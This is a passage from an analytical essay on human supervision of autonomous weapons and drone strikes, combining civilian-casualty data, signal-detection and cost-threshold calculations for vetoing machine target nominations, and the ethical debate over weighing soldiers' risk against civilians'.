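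Investigators rarely examine successful strikes in this much detail. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group of US military officers, several of them drone pilots, describes one in Iraq. A Predator stopped a huge car bomb a minute before it would have reached about 800 US and Iraqi troops. The crew may have been as worried and as sure as the analysts in Kabul. Investigating only mistaken strikes can't show how often the same readiness to attack saves lives.

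### Strikes in support of troops

Human Rights Watch tracked reported airstrikes in Afghanistan from late 2005 to July 2008 and compared two kinds. Commanders chose the targets of planned strikes in advance. Unplanned strikes were quick responses, often to help troops after insurgents attacked them. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) gives these figures for strikes that killed civilians:

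| Year | Bombings that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Planned strikes among these bombings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 1 |

Of the 35 bombings in the table, 33 (about 94%) were unplanned. The table includes only strikes that killed civilians, so it can't show whether unplanned strikes were more likely to do so. If 94% of all strikes were unplanned, the two kinds were equally likely to kill civilians. If only half were unplanned, unplanned strikes were 16.5 times as likely to kill civilians. Human Rights Watch counted bombs from the Air Force's daily summaries, but that total doesn't show how many strikes were planned.

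Strikes for troops in contact probably did carry more risk for civilians than planned strikes. Before a planned strike, staff can watch a building for days, estimate who else is inside and choose a suitable bomb, whereas a commander under fire may have minutes. Human Rights Watch urged the US and NATO not to carry out strikes for troops in contact without an adequate estimate of the likely harm to civilians. Insurgents had also retreated into villages, so some of these strikes hit places full of people. These differences would lead to more civilian deaths even if nobody in the aircraft or on the ground became more willing to fire.

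Besides strikes for troops in contact, the unplanned group included strikes on insurgents who had already retreated and strikes made before an attack began, under rules allowing "anticipatory self-defense." Some of the dead may have been bystanders, like the second man in the farmhouse, and their deaths would not count as false alarms.

Policy changes seem to have reduced civilian deaths from airstrikes while troops were still in danger. In July 2007, the US and NATO announced that they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks that might harm civilians. Airstrikes killed 272 civilians in the first seven months of that year and 49 in the last five, although the total weight of bombs increased. A few very deadly strikes can dominate such totals, and deaths rose again in 2008, so this is only modest evidence that commanders can reduce civilian deaths without first removing the threat to their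 troops.

### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of Afghan data from 2010 and 2011, which found that drones were ten times as likely as conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. You might expect drones to harm fewer civilians if being safe made crews more careful. The study appears to be by Larry Lewis, an analyst of civilian harm in military operations.

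"Ten times as likely" could mean per strike, per mission or per hour in the air, and the choice matters because drones spend many more hours watching than attacking. The ratio could also be based on very few incidents. If there were only three harmful drone strikes, one more or fewer could change the ratio a lot, whereas a few more or fewer would hardly change it if there were 20.

Even an exact rate per strike would not isolate the effect of the crew's safety. In another invented example, urgent strikes harm civilians 10% of the time and planned ones 1% of the time, whichever aircraft carries them out. If 80% of drone strikes are urgent but only 20% of strikes by crewed aircraft are, the rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%. Drones would look almost three times as dangerous purely because they had different missions. This mix can't produce a ratio of ten, but differences in training, information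 and available time could increase the ratio.

The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. Drone crews often keep watching after a strike, as the Uruzgan crew did, whereas a fast jet may have left. Investigators are more likely to learn about civilian deaths that a camera recorded. If many deaths from crewed aircraft went uncounted, the real difference between drones and crewed aircraft would be smaller than the reported one.

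So the ratio doesn't show that distance makes people careless, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that removing the crew from danger is enough to make strikes safer for civilians. If the crew's safety did help, either other features of drone strikes more than offset the benefit or the count is badly wrong.

Some evidence suggests that danger to an aircraft's crew can contribute to a mistaken strike. In October 2015, a crewed gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Krebs writes that the crew believed they were under threat and so flew a much wider circle than planned, which gave the aircraft's sensors a poorer view and made its targeting less precise. In signal detection terms, self-threat seems to have lowered sensitivity. A drone crew could have flown closer without risking their lives, which is the advantage Arkin claimed for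 robots. But the gunship also had equipment failures and had left without its full list of protected sites, and the crew were searching for a building from a vague description, so they might have attacked the hospital even if they had felt safe.

### Whether troops trust a pilot who is safe

The people on the ground may not want a pilot who is out of danger. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald surveyed US air controllers and observers in 2014 and 2015. Anderson and colleagues quote their finding that almost 90% of respondents preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Schneider and MacDonald concluded that respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game".

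Anderson and colleagues disagreed, partly because of who was surveyed. The survey included observers who give targeting information but are not qualified to control an airstrike. It did not record which respondents came from special operations units, which tended to have the most experience with drones. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft and may have preferred those to drones.

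Their other objection was that controllers kept asking for drones. In the fighting against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", meaning close enough to put friendly troops at significant risk of injury. Some hit within 25 metres of them. But a controller who needs a small missile in a narrow street may choose a drone because a jet's bomb is too big, even if he would rather have a pilot overhead. The requests show that troops were willing to use drones when it mattered, but they are weak evidence of which aircraft the troops would have preferred with the same weapons and view. Several of the officers making this case flew drones, so they had a reputation to defend.

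There is some reason to fear friendly fire from drones. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a strike that killed two US servicemen while a platoon was under fire in Helmand province. The people involved were at four locations and included a drone crew in Nevada and an analyst in Indiana. Each extra location may have increased the chance of confusion.

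A jet pilot also may not share the danger that soldiers face. He can crash or be shot down but, like the French drone crews in Niger, may have little to fear from the gunman on the ground. If soldiers still trust him more, it may be because he has accepted danger on their behalf, or because they think he understands their situation. We couldn't infer from either reason how much evidence he requires before firing.

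Even a perfect survey of troops would leave out most of the people at risk from a false alarm. A controller may trust a pilot who responds quickly and hits the right spot, and for soldiers under fire those are good reasons. But the passengers in Uruzgan would have been safer with a crew that was slower to believe they were attackers. A crew could therefore earn the troops' trust by being ready to fire, while making mistakes that mainly harm people outside the survey.

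## Calculating when to veto a machine's engagement

A simple rule calculates the point at which a supervisor should veto an attack from how harmful a false alarm and a miss would be. Someone first has to decide how much a soldier's life counts against a stranger's. The rule also shows what a supervisor who never felt fear would decide. Comparing those decisions with and without danger to the supervisor shows how much a calm supervisor's own safety should affect the decision.

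### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the probability that the man on the rooftop is a gunman, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the supervisor lets the weapon fire, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because firing is an error only if the man is harmless. If the supervisor issues a veto, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

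which is the same as

p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M.

The left side is the odds that the man is a gunman, so the supervisor should allow the engagement only if those odds exceed the harm of a false alarm (F) divided by the harm of a miss (M). The threshold probability, at which the two choices have equal expected harm, is p = F ÷ (F + M). If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the odds must be better than 2 to 1, which is a threshold probability of 67%.

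Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that people in the fog of war are justified in acting when the evidence passes a certain threshold and inaction seems riskier than action. The cost rule combines these two conditions into one, because the risks of action and inaction determine the threshold.

Each cost is the value of an error minus the value of the correct decision about the same person. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use this subtraction in their formula in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for people who check an AI's work.

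The subtraction matters when even a correct attack does harm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss, which leaves a gunman free, does 0.5, but the missile would also do 0.1 to builders on the next roof whether or not the target is a gunman. A miss is now only 0.4 worse than a hit, and a false alarm is 1.1 worse than correctly holding fire. The required odds that the target is a gunman rise from 2 to 2.75, and the threshold probability from 67% to 73%. If the expected harm to the builders were more than 0.5, the supervisor should veto the attack even if the target were certainly a gunman.

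Real supervisors can misjudge either side of the rule. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, the vast majority through human error. In some, people missed signs that civilians were present, which makes the estimated harm from an attack too low. In others, they mistook civilians for combatants, which makes the probability too high.

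The costs are also averages. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, distinguish uncertainty about what something is from uncertainty about how good or bad the result will be. A gunman the supervisor spares may kill nobody or five soldiers. If only the average matters, a 10% chance of him killing five soldiers is as bad as a 50% chance of him killing one. A commander who especially dreads losing a whole patrol could give the first risk a higher cost and leave the rest of the calculation the same.

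Few commanders would be willing to put a number on the harm of a mistaken killing, but the rule also works backwards. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. The paper explains that he is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a supervisor who allows attacks at 90% certainty but no lower is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. An army could therefore ask its supervisors how sure they need to be and work out the relative harms from their answers.

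### What a nomination adds

Before the machine nominates anyone, the supervisor can judge whether a person is a target only from the base rate. Suppose one in five people the machine examines is a target, so the base odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the machine nominates 90% of the targets and 10% of everyone else.

Of 1,000 people, 200 are targets and the machine nominates 180 of them. It also nominates 80 of the 800 harmless people. That makes 260 nominations, of which 180, or 69%, are right. The general formula is

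odds after a nomination = base odds × hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate,

which here gives 0.25 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 2.25.

A machine that classifies 90% of each group correctly is therefore wrong in 31% of its nominations, because harmless people far outnumber targets. If only one person in a hundred were a target, it would be wrong in 92% of them. Patriot crews in 2003 faced a far greater imbalance.

Any further evidence has to come from what the supervisor sees of the man. Like the signs in the Kabul example, this evidence multiplies the odds, and its strength is how many times likelier the supervisor would be to see it if the man were a target than if he were harmless. The strength needed is the odds required to justify an attack, given the harm each kind of mistake would do, divided by the odds after the nomination. If the result is below 1, the supervisor should sometimes allow an attack even when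 what they see slightly suggests that the man is harmless.

The same arithmetic shows when the strict and liberal supervisors invented earlier each have the right criterion. They judged equal numbers of hostile and harmless people, so the base odds were 1. A person at the strict supervisor's criterion is about 2.6 times as likely to be hostile as harmless, so that criterion is best if a false alarm is about 2.6 times as bad as a miss. The liberal supervisor's criterion is best if a miss is worse by the same ratio.

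### The rooftop at three levels of danger

Suppose the harm of a false alarm is always 1. The harm of a miss is 1 if the shooter and the troops are both exposed to the gunman, 0.5 if only the troops are, and 0.05 if nobody is near him. These values are invented, and how much soldiers' risk may count against civilians' risk is a separate question. The supervisor's sensitivity (d′) is 1.5, so they can usually tell a launcher from a pipe but sometimes make mistakes.

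| Who is exposed | Cost of a miss | Threshold probability | Evidence needed from the supervisor's own view | Wrong nominations let through | Right nominations vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter and troops | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 1 | 42% | 10% |
| Troops only | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 to 1 | 25% | 20% |
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.95 | 8.9 to 1 | 1.4% | 76% |

The error rates come from the bell curves described earlier, with the targets' curve now centred on 1.5. If L is the evidence needed, the best criterion is

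ln(L) ÷ d′ + d′ ÷ 2,

where ln is the natural logarithm. When only the troops are exposed, this is −0.12 ÷ 1.5 + 0.75, or 0.67. A quarter of the harmless people's curve lies above that point, and a fifth of the targets' curve lies below it.

Moving the shooter to a safe place cuts the share of wrong nominations that go unvetoed from 42% to 25%. Removing the danger to the troops as well cuts it to 1.4%. Per 1,000 people examined, the weapon attacks 33 harmless people when everyone is exposed, 20 when only the troops are, and one when nobody is. So even a calm person should veto more readily from a distance, and much more readily when there is nobody to protect.

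With soldiers in the street below the gunman, a supervisor in Nevada who follows the rule perfectly still lets a quarter of the wrong nominations through. An investigator who saw only the resulting deaths might conclude that the supervisor had panicked or was careless about killing. But a calm, careful supervisor would produce the same record, given the harm from each kind of error, the base rate and a mediocre view of the roof.

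Per 1,000 people, the supervisor makes 51 errors on nominations when everyone is exposed and 57 when only the troops are. Attacks on harmless people make up about two-thirds of the errors in the first case and about a third in the second. An overall accuracy score would hide most of this difference, as it would with the strict and liberal supervisors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns more generally that AI decision aids can lead to equally good performance while changing how much evidence their users require and which errors they make.

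How much the shooter's danger matters compared with the troops' danger depends on the invented costs. Here, moving the shooter away halves the cost of a miss, and removing the danger to the troops then divides it by ten. For the two changes to affect the required evidence by the same factor, the cost with only the troops exposed would have to be about 0.22. The shooter's danger would then account for more than three-quarters of the original cost, which seems too much if several soldiers are on the same street.

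If the shooter is one of five equally exposed people, and each life counts the same, moving the shooter away reduces the harm from a miss only from 1.0 to 0.8. The share of wrong nominations that get through then falls from 42% to 36%. But if a remote-controlled gun replaces the only person at an outpost, the harm from a miss could fall from 1.0 to 0.05, and moving the shooter away would bring almost all the benefit its advocates hope for. The argument from distance is therefore stronger for weapons that guard empty places than for weapons that support troops.

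The supervisor's usefulness also depends on the danger to troops. When troops are exposed, letting the machine attack everyone it nominates would carry a penalty of 80 per 1,000 people examined, and vetoing every nomination would carry a penalty of 90. The supervisor reduces this to 38 by vetoing selectively. When no troops are nearby, vetoing everything carries a penalty of only 9, and selective vetoes reduce it to 7.9, which is little better than switching the weapon off.

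### A machine already tuned to protect troops

Suppose that, to protect troops, the designers made the machine more likely to nominate people. It now nominates 98% of the targets, but also 40% of the harmless people. A supervisor might think it is safe to follow the machine's nominations because its settings already account for the danger to the troops.

Out of 1,000 people, the machine now nominates 196 targets and 320 harmless people, so only 38% of its nominations are right. If only the troops are at risk, the supervisor's own view needs to favour "target" by at least 3.3 to 1 to approve an engagement, up from 0.89 to 1. At that threshold, the supervisor would veto 94% of the wrong nominations and 52% of the right ones.

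If the supervisor keeps the old criterion, the weapon attacks 80 harmless people per 1,000 examined instead of 20. The designers have already allowed for the danger to the troops by making the machine nominate people more readily, and the supervisor allows for it again by approving nominations on weak evidence.

A supervisor who adjusts perfectly to the loosened machine keeps the number of harmless people attacked at about 20, but more targets are left free to attack the troops. The original machine overlooked 20 targets and the supervisor vetoed 37 more, which left 57. The loosened machine overlooks only four, but the supervisor has to veto 101, which leaves 105. Because the loosened machine nominates about half of everyone it sees, a nomination carries little information, and the supervisor has to rely mostly on their own eyesight, which is weaker than the machine's.

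Part of the damage comes from a slight drop in the machine's sensitivity. With bell curves of equal width, lowering the original machine's threshold until it nominated 98% of targets would raise its false alarm rate to about 31%, not 40%. Even then, 91 targets would escape.

A supervisor therefore needs to know the machine's hit rate and false-alarm rate, preferably for places like the one on the screen. If a software update changes these rates, the supervisor's criterion has to change too, even though the screen looks the same. The supervisor still has to weigh the harm of approving a wrong engagement against the harm of vetoing a right one, because the machine's nomination shows only that the evidence passed a threshold somebody else set.

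### When the supervisor and the machine watch the same video

Multiplying the machine's evidence by the supervisor's is valid only if the two are independent, meaning that whether a person is harmless or hostile, the machine's mistakes don't make the supervisor's more likely. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, make this assumption for an autonomous weapon. They suggest it might hold if the machine and the operator relied on different properties of the target, such as its appearance and the electromagnetic signals it emits.

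When a supervisor watches the same video that the machine has just classified, a shadow that makes the pipe look like a launcher to the software may well mislead the supervisor too. In the extreme case, the supervisor's judgment always matches the software's classification and adds no information. The odds after a nomination by the original machine then stay at 2.25 to 1, however convincing the picture is.

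Suppose the supervisor doesn't realise this and treats the picture as new evidence, as strong as the machine's nomination (9 to 1). They calculate odds of 2.25 × 9, or about 20 to 1, and conclude that the man is 95% likely to be a gunman, when the real probability is still 69%. A probability of 95% is just enough to approve an attack even with nobody near him. Patriot operators may have made a similar mistake near Karbala, where they grew more confident because their reports agreed.

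Less extreme overlap also does harm. The harmless people on a supervisor's screen are there because they looked like targets to the machine, so a supervisor who scored a d′ of 1.5 on random people might manage only 0.5 on these. With troops exposed, the best such a supervisor can do is let through 49% of the wrong nominations and veto 31% of the right ones. An army should therefore test its supervisors on the machine's nominations, including its mistakes.

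Meyer and Kuchar warned that people and their decision aids often receive correlated information, which reduces the benefit of combining them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied the case where the person also doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, some way of using its advice is guaranteed to help. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, help is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough, or the person poor enough, to make up for the overlap.

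Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of language models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. Asking a model to argue against the obvious answer reduced these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but no other prompt produced a negative correlation. Forecasting is too unlike spotting a rocket launcher for these figures to be used to predict how much a supervisor's errors would overlap with the machine's. But they show that the overlap can vary greatly from one task to another, so an army would have to measure it.

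A second sensor, a call to someone on the ground, or knowledge that builders were expecting a delivery of pipes would give the supervisor evidence that is closer to independent. For this reason, Devitt and colleagues recommend drawing on diverse and independent sources. A sharper copy of the same picture might raise the supervisor's sensitivity, but it would be less useful for catching mistakes that the supervisor and the machine share.

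### Looking again before deciding

The calculation so far has included only two choices, attacking now and never attacking. Often the supervisor can also keep the man in view and decide a little later. Doctors have a similar option when they can order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) showed that they then need two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and test in between.

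Waiting helps the supervisor because holding fire for a moment is not yet a miss. Suppose only the troops are exposed, so a miss has a weight of 0.5, and there is a 20% chance that a gunman does harm before the supervisor gets a second look. In that look, which is independent of the first, the supervisor correctly identifies 90% of targets and 90% of harmless people.

If the man is a gunman, waiting has an expected loss of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a final veto. The harm he may do before the second look accounts for 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. In the other 80% of cases, the second look may wrongly clear him, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04. If the man is harmless, waiting has an expected loss of 0.10, because the second look may mistake him for a gunman.

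| Chance that a gunman does his harm during the wait | Veto for good if the probability of a target is below | Wait and look again | Fire at once if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 22–87% | 87% |
| 60% | 36% | 36–74% | 74% |
| 89% or more | 67% | Never | 67% |

The original machine's nominations are right 69% of the time. With no other evidence and no chance to wait, the supervisor should let the weapon fire, because 69% is just above the threshold of 67%. If waiting is possible and carries only a 20% chance of letting the gunman do harm, the supervisor should look again, and should fire at once only if the probability that the nomination is right is above 87%. Being able to wait therefore makes a calm supervisor much stricter about attacking immediately, even though the soldiers matter just as much as before. Distance reduces the expected harm from waiting only if the supervisor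 would otherwise have been the person the gunman threatened.

The second look also has to be accurate. If it were right only 60% of the time, and the chance of harm during the wait were still 20%, waiting would be best only between about 63% and 70%. This fits Devitt and colleagues' observation that people have increasingly expected militaries to hold fire under uncertainty as surveillance has improved. Better cameras make waiting more worthwhile, so an attack on weak evidence is harder to justify than it used to be.

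A supervisor can hold fire for a second look only if the controls allow it. If a veto makes the weapon drop the target, every wrong veto does as much harm as a miss, so the supervisor should veto less often. Designers could add a button that holds fire while the machine keeps tracking the target. With an on-the-loop weapon, which fires after a countdown unless the supervisor vetoes, the button would also have to stop the countdown, or the machine would fire during the second look.

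### How much of the decision belongs to the supervisor

In Douer and Meyer's model, a weapon classifies everyone it detects as a target or not, and a human makes the final decision. A rational human uses a lenient criterion for people the machine has classified as targets and a much stricter one for everyone else.

With the original machine and only the troops exposed, the lenient criterion is the 0.89 to 1 calculated above. Only 2.7% of the people the machine passes over are targets, so the human would need evidence of 72 to 1 to attack one of them. A human with a d′ of 1.5 would almost never see evidence that strong. The supervisors in this example can't attack people the machine has passed over, and letting them do so would therefore change little.

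The model leaves out time, so the best decision is the same whether the human has to press a button to approve the attack (in the loop) or to stop it (on the loop). This is correct for a supervisor who always responds in time, but a slow supervisor will miss attacks that should go ahead with an in-the-loop weapon and allow attacks that should be stopped with an on-the-loop weapon.

Douer and Meyer wanted to measure how much of the outcome is the human's doing. They start with how unpredictable the final decision is, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They then work out how much of that uncertainty remains for someone who already knows the machine's classification. The human's share is

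entropy of the decision, given the machine's classification ÷ entropy of the decision.

The share is 0 if the human always follows the machine and 1 if the human's decisions are unrelated to the machine's classifications. It falls below 20% when both use the same weights for errors and the machine's d′ is more than twice the human's. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have little influence and still take the blame when something goes wrong.

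In the rooftop example, the formula gives an ideal supervisor a share of 29% when everyone is exposed, 39% when only the troops are, and 65% when nobody is. The machine and the supervisor's eyesight are the same in all three cases. The supervisor's share rises because the machine's criterion stays fixed while the supervisor becomes stricter and overrules it more often.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with 30 students. The students inspected rectangles that represented factory products and decided whether each came from a longer, defective group. A red or green light showed them the verdict of an aid that was much better than they were at telling the two groups apart (d′ of 2.3 compared with 1.0).

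One version of the aid had a criterion that suited the students' rewards and penalties. The other was so loose that it flagged 99.6% of the defective items and 65% of the intact ones. Switching to the loose aid should have raised the students' share of the decision from 12% to 73%, but it rose from 43% to 85%. The students therefore took over more of the decision when the warnings were less informative, although they relied too little on the better-matched aid. They had practised with each aid for 50 trials and learned after every answer whether they were right. Weapon supervisors rarely get such quick and reliable feedback, and the model can't show whether they would keep to a calculated threshold.

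A large share does not mean that the human is helping. A supervisor who tossed a coin over each of the original machine's nominations would have a share of 47%, more than the ideal supervisor's 39% with troops exposed. The measure also assumes that people perform steadily. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which extends the model to past events, notes that it does not directly apply when learning or fatigue changes the human's contribution over time. To find out whether its supervisors were useful, an army would have to count the errors they prevented and the errors they added.

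Even an ideal human may not prevent many errors when supervising a capable machine. According to Meyer and Kuchar, a person with a d′ of 1 who makes the best possible use of a machine with a d′ of 2 raises the combined d′ to only about 2.06. Their approximation gives about 2.8 for the machine and supervisor in the rooftop example, compared with 2.6 for the machine alone.

Moving the machine's criterion could therefore achieve much the same result as adding a supervisor. Suppose the designers set the criterion to the best point for protecting troops, given the penalties above, and let the machine fire by itself. For every 1,000 people, it would attack about 15 harmless ones and fail to attack 64 targets. The original machine with an ideal supervisor would attack 20 harmless people and fail to attack 57 targets. The total penalties are about 46 for the machine alone and 48 for the supervised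 one, so the machine alone does slightly better.

This comparison assumes the machine's error rates are the same on this street as they were in testing. If its designers trained it in a place with no building sites, it might nominate every man carrying a pipe, and its criterion would not correct for that. A supervisor who noticed the machine identifying a whole crew of builders as gunmen could stop relying on its nominations before the next countdown ended.

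## How much soldiers' risk may count against civilians' risk

The cost rule gives a threshold only after someone has decided how much a soldier's death counts relative to a stranger's. In the rooftop example, with only the troops exposed, a miss did half as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose that is because a gunman who is left alone kills one soldier half the time, and every life counts the same. The threshold probability is then 67%. With the same evidence about the man, the threshold falls to 50% if a soldier's life counts double and to 17% if it counts ten times as much. If the stranger's life counts double instead, the threshold rises to 80%.

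### Whose safety comes first

In 2005, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin proposed a doctrine for fighting terrorism that ranks whom an army should protect first. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) summarises the doctrine as putting a state's own civilians, and any others under its "effective control", ahead of its soldiers, but its soldiers ahead of civilians in territory it doesn't control. Kasher and Yadlin's reason is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and the state owes its citizens a protection it doesn't owe foreigners.

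The philosopher Avishai Margalit and the political theorist Michael Walzer replied in 2009 with imaginary cases, which Luban also describes. Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz, and soldiers have to retake it. The civilians inside are first Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American protesters against it, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. None of these changes seems to alter how careful the soldiers must be, so Margalit and Walzer concluded that soldiers must accept the same risks for the Lebanese as for the Israelis. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this the "as-if" thesis, because a commander should weigh harm to foreign civilians as if those civilians were fellow citizens.

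Kasher and Yadlin objected in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz is in Israel and so under Israel's effective control. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army doesn't need to attack a place it already controls. This seems right, so effective control is a poor way to decide how much care soldiers owe people on a battlefield.

Both pairs want armies to try to spare civilians. Kasher and Yadlin pointed out that Israel used leaflets and more than 150,000 phone calls to warn people in Gaza during its 2008–2009 operation there. They accepted that an army must take on burdens to protect civilians but denied that these must include danger to soldiers. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are sick, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere to go. Finding out who has stayed will usually put soldiers at risk. Margalit and Walzer later added that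 they weren't asking states to treat foreigners like citizens in every way, since the US, for example, doesn't owe Afghans health care.

This dispute is about civilians near a target, but the man on the rooftop is the target and may himself be a civilian. Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine requires convincing evidence, though not certainty, that a person is involved in terrorism, so ranking soldiers above foreign civilians doesn't allow an army to shoot someone merely because he might be a gunman. If the smallest risk to a soldier outweighed any risk to a stranger, the threshold probability would be zero, and nobody in the dispute defends that. A supervisor can't work out from a ranking whether a soldier's life counts for slightly more than a stranger's or ten times as much.

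### Comparing the risks

Luban suggests comparing how much risk each side gains or loses when soldiers choose one tactic over another. His example, taken from Walzer, is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, which gave any Germans a chance to come out shooting.

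In Luban's invented numbers, one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, and Richards has a 50% chance of injury if he gives a warning and Germans are inside. Giving a warning therefore adds 5 percentage points to his risk. Without a warning, any civilian in the cellar is certain to be hurt, so Luban puts the ratio of civilian risk to Richards's risk at 20 to 1. That ratio compares Richards's average risk across all occupied cellars with the risk to civilians who are definitely in one. If each civilian cellar holds one person, the ratio per cellar is 18 to 1, because a tenth of the cellars hold no civilians. At either ratio, Richards would be treating a stranger's life as worth far less than his own if he gave no warning.

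Luban argues that because all lives have equal worth, soldiers may not spare themselves a small risk by imposing a larger one on civilians. He thinks military honour may require even more of them. But he thinks the size of the risk matters, and that a 50% chance of injury would be too much to demand of Richards. When Luban put the general problem to officers who taught ethics at West Point, one wrote that a soldier need not value his own life less than a civilian's but "must not treat his own life as more valuable". Luban received only a handful of replies, all from career officers with philosophical training, so they don't show what most soldiers think.

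The same comparison applies to a supervisor who can wait for the second look described earlier. Of every 100 people the original machine nominates, about 31 are harmless. Firing at once kills all 31, while waiting kills about three of them, which saves 28. But waiting also gives about 19 gunmen a chance to do harm, and if half of them each kill a soldier, about ten soldiers die. Firing at once is better only if a soldier's life counts for at least about three times as much as a harmless stranger's.

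Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, dispute the idea that soldiers are always safer than the civilians around them. They argue that soldiers face dangers such as mines and enemy fire aimed at them, whereas civilians can usually leave or take cover. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replies that in wars from Korea to Gaza, civilians have been in far greater danger than soldiers. Neither comparison settles what to do about the man on the rooftop, because the supervisor needs to know how much more danger the soldiers will face if the weapon holds fire and how likely the man is to be harmless.

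### A supervisor who accepts risk for other people

Unlike Richards, who accepted a risk to himself, a supervisor in Nevada who vetoes the attack on the rooftop accepts a risk to soldiers who may never learn that anyone made the choice.

Distance weakens one argument for putting soldiers first. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests that it is more coherent for soldiers to put their own lives ahead of enemy civilians' lives than for their state to do so. You can care more about your own survival than a stranger's without thinking that you matter more. The supervisor's survival isn't at stake, so they can't appeal to this reason. Luban makes the same point about officers who write rules at headquarters.

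Loyalty to soldiers might also seem to justify giving their lives extra weight. Luban cites a study in which US military medical staff overwhelmingly said they would treat a wounded American before a wounded enemy or ally, "Because he's our brother". He objects that if such loyalty settled the matter, an army could reduce what it owes to civilians by training its soldiers to care about each other. His objection is a good reason not to give soldiers' lives extra weight out of loyalty, but it doesn't justify giving them less weight than anyone else's.

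Kasher and Yadlin's argument holds up better when the supervisor is remote, because it depends on what a state owes its soldiers. A supervisor acts for the state and so shares that duty, even if they are safe themselves. Kasher and Yadlin imagine a soldier asking what justifies the risk the state asks him to take. They think the state can justify the risks that a mission requires, but not extra risk to spare a terrorist's neighbours in territory the state doesn't control. The soldiers in the street could ask the same question of a supervisor who holds fire.

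Walzer answers that avoiding the killing of innocent people is one of the reasons a state can rightly give for putting its soldiers at risk. He adds that Kasher and Yadlin already accept the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. That rule will sometimes exclude the attack that is safest for soldiers, so Kasher and Yadlin can't consistently reject all extra risk to them.

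Margalit and Walzer's view has a different problem when the person deciding is safe. They argued that soldiers show a real intention not to kill civilians through the risks they accept. A supervisor can't show it this way, since other people bear the risks. A supervisor who vetoed every attack would never kill a civilian and might get soldiers killed, without taking any personal risk.

The duty to accept risk passes to the troops if it belongs to the army as a whole, which seems the better view. The army is using violence partly to protect these soldiers, so they can't reasonably expect strangers to bear all the risk of its mistakes. It is also not unusual for one person to accept a risk on another's behalf. Walzer expects officers to weigh the danger to their own men whenever they look for an attack that is safer for civilians. But an officer has authority over those men and has to answer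 for their deaths. A supervisor from another service or an allied country has this authority only if the troops' commander or government grants it.

Kasher and Yadlin argue that a large operation can't work if every soldier and commander decides separately how much extra risk is acceptable, so they want one principle for everybody. For the same reason, soldiers on a street shouldn't have one supervisor who requires 50% certainty in the morning and another who requires 80% in the afternoon. Under Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine, when intelligence is uncertain, an authority sets the threshold probability based only on how bad it would be to ignore a real threat, although other parts of the doctrine cover harm to bystanders.

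Olsthoorn suggests in *Ethics for Drone Operators* that drone operators' safety might make them more impartial, because they can put local people's interests first without endangering themselves, which ordinary soldiers often can't do. He describes an acting sergeant who, on her first day overseeing a Reaper crew, insisted that a shape on the back of a Taliban target's motorbike was a child. Everyone else thought it was a parcel, but she was right. Being impartial is harder when a mistake will get soldiers hurt, but their danger gives the supervisor no better reason to believe that the shape is a parcel.

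### Doubt and precautions

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the US signed but never ratified. Under Article 50, an attacker must treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

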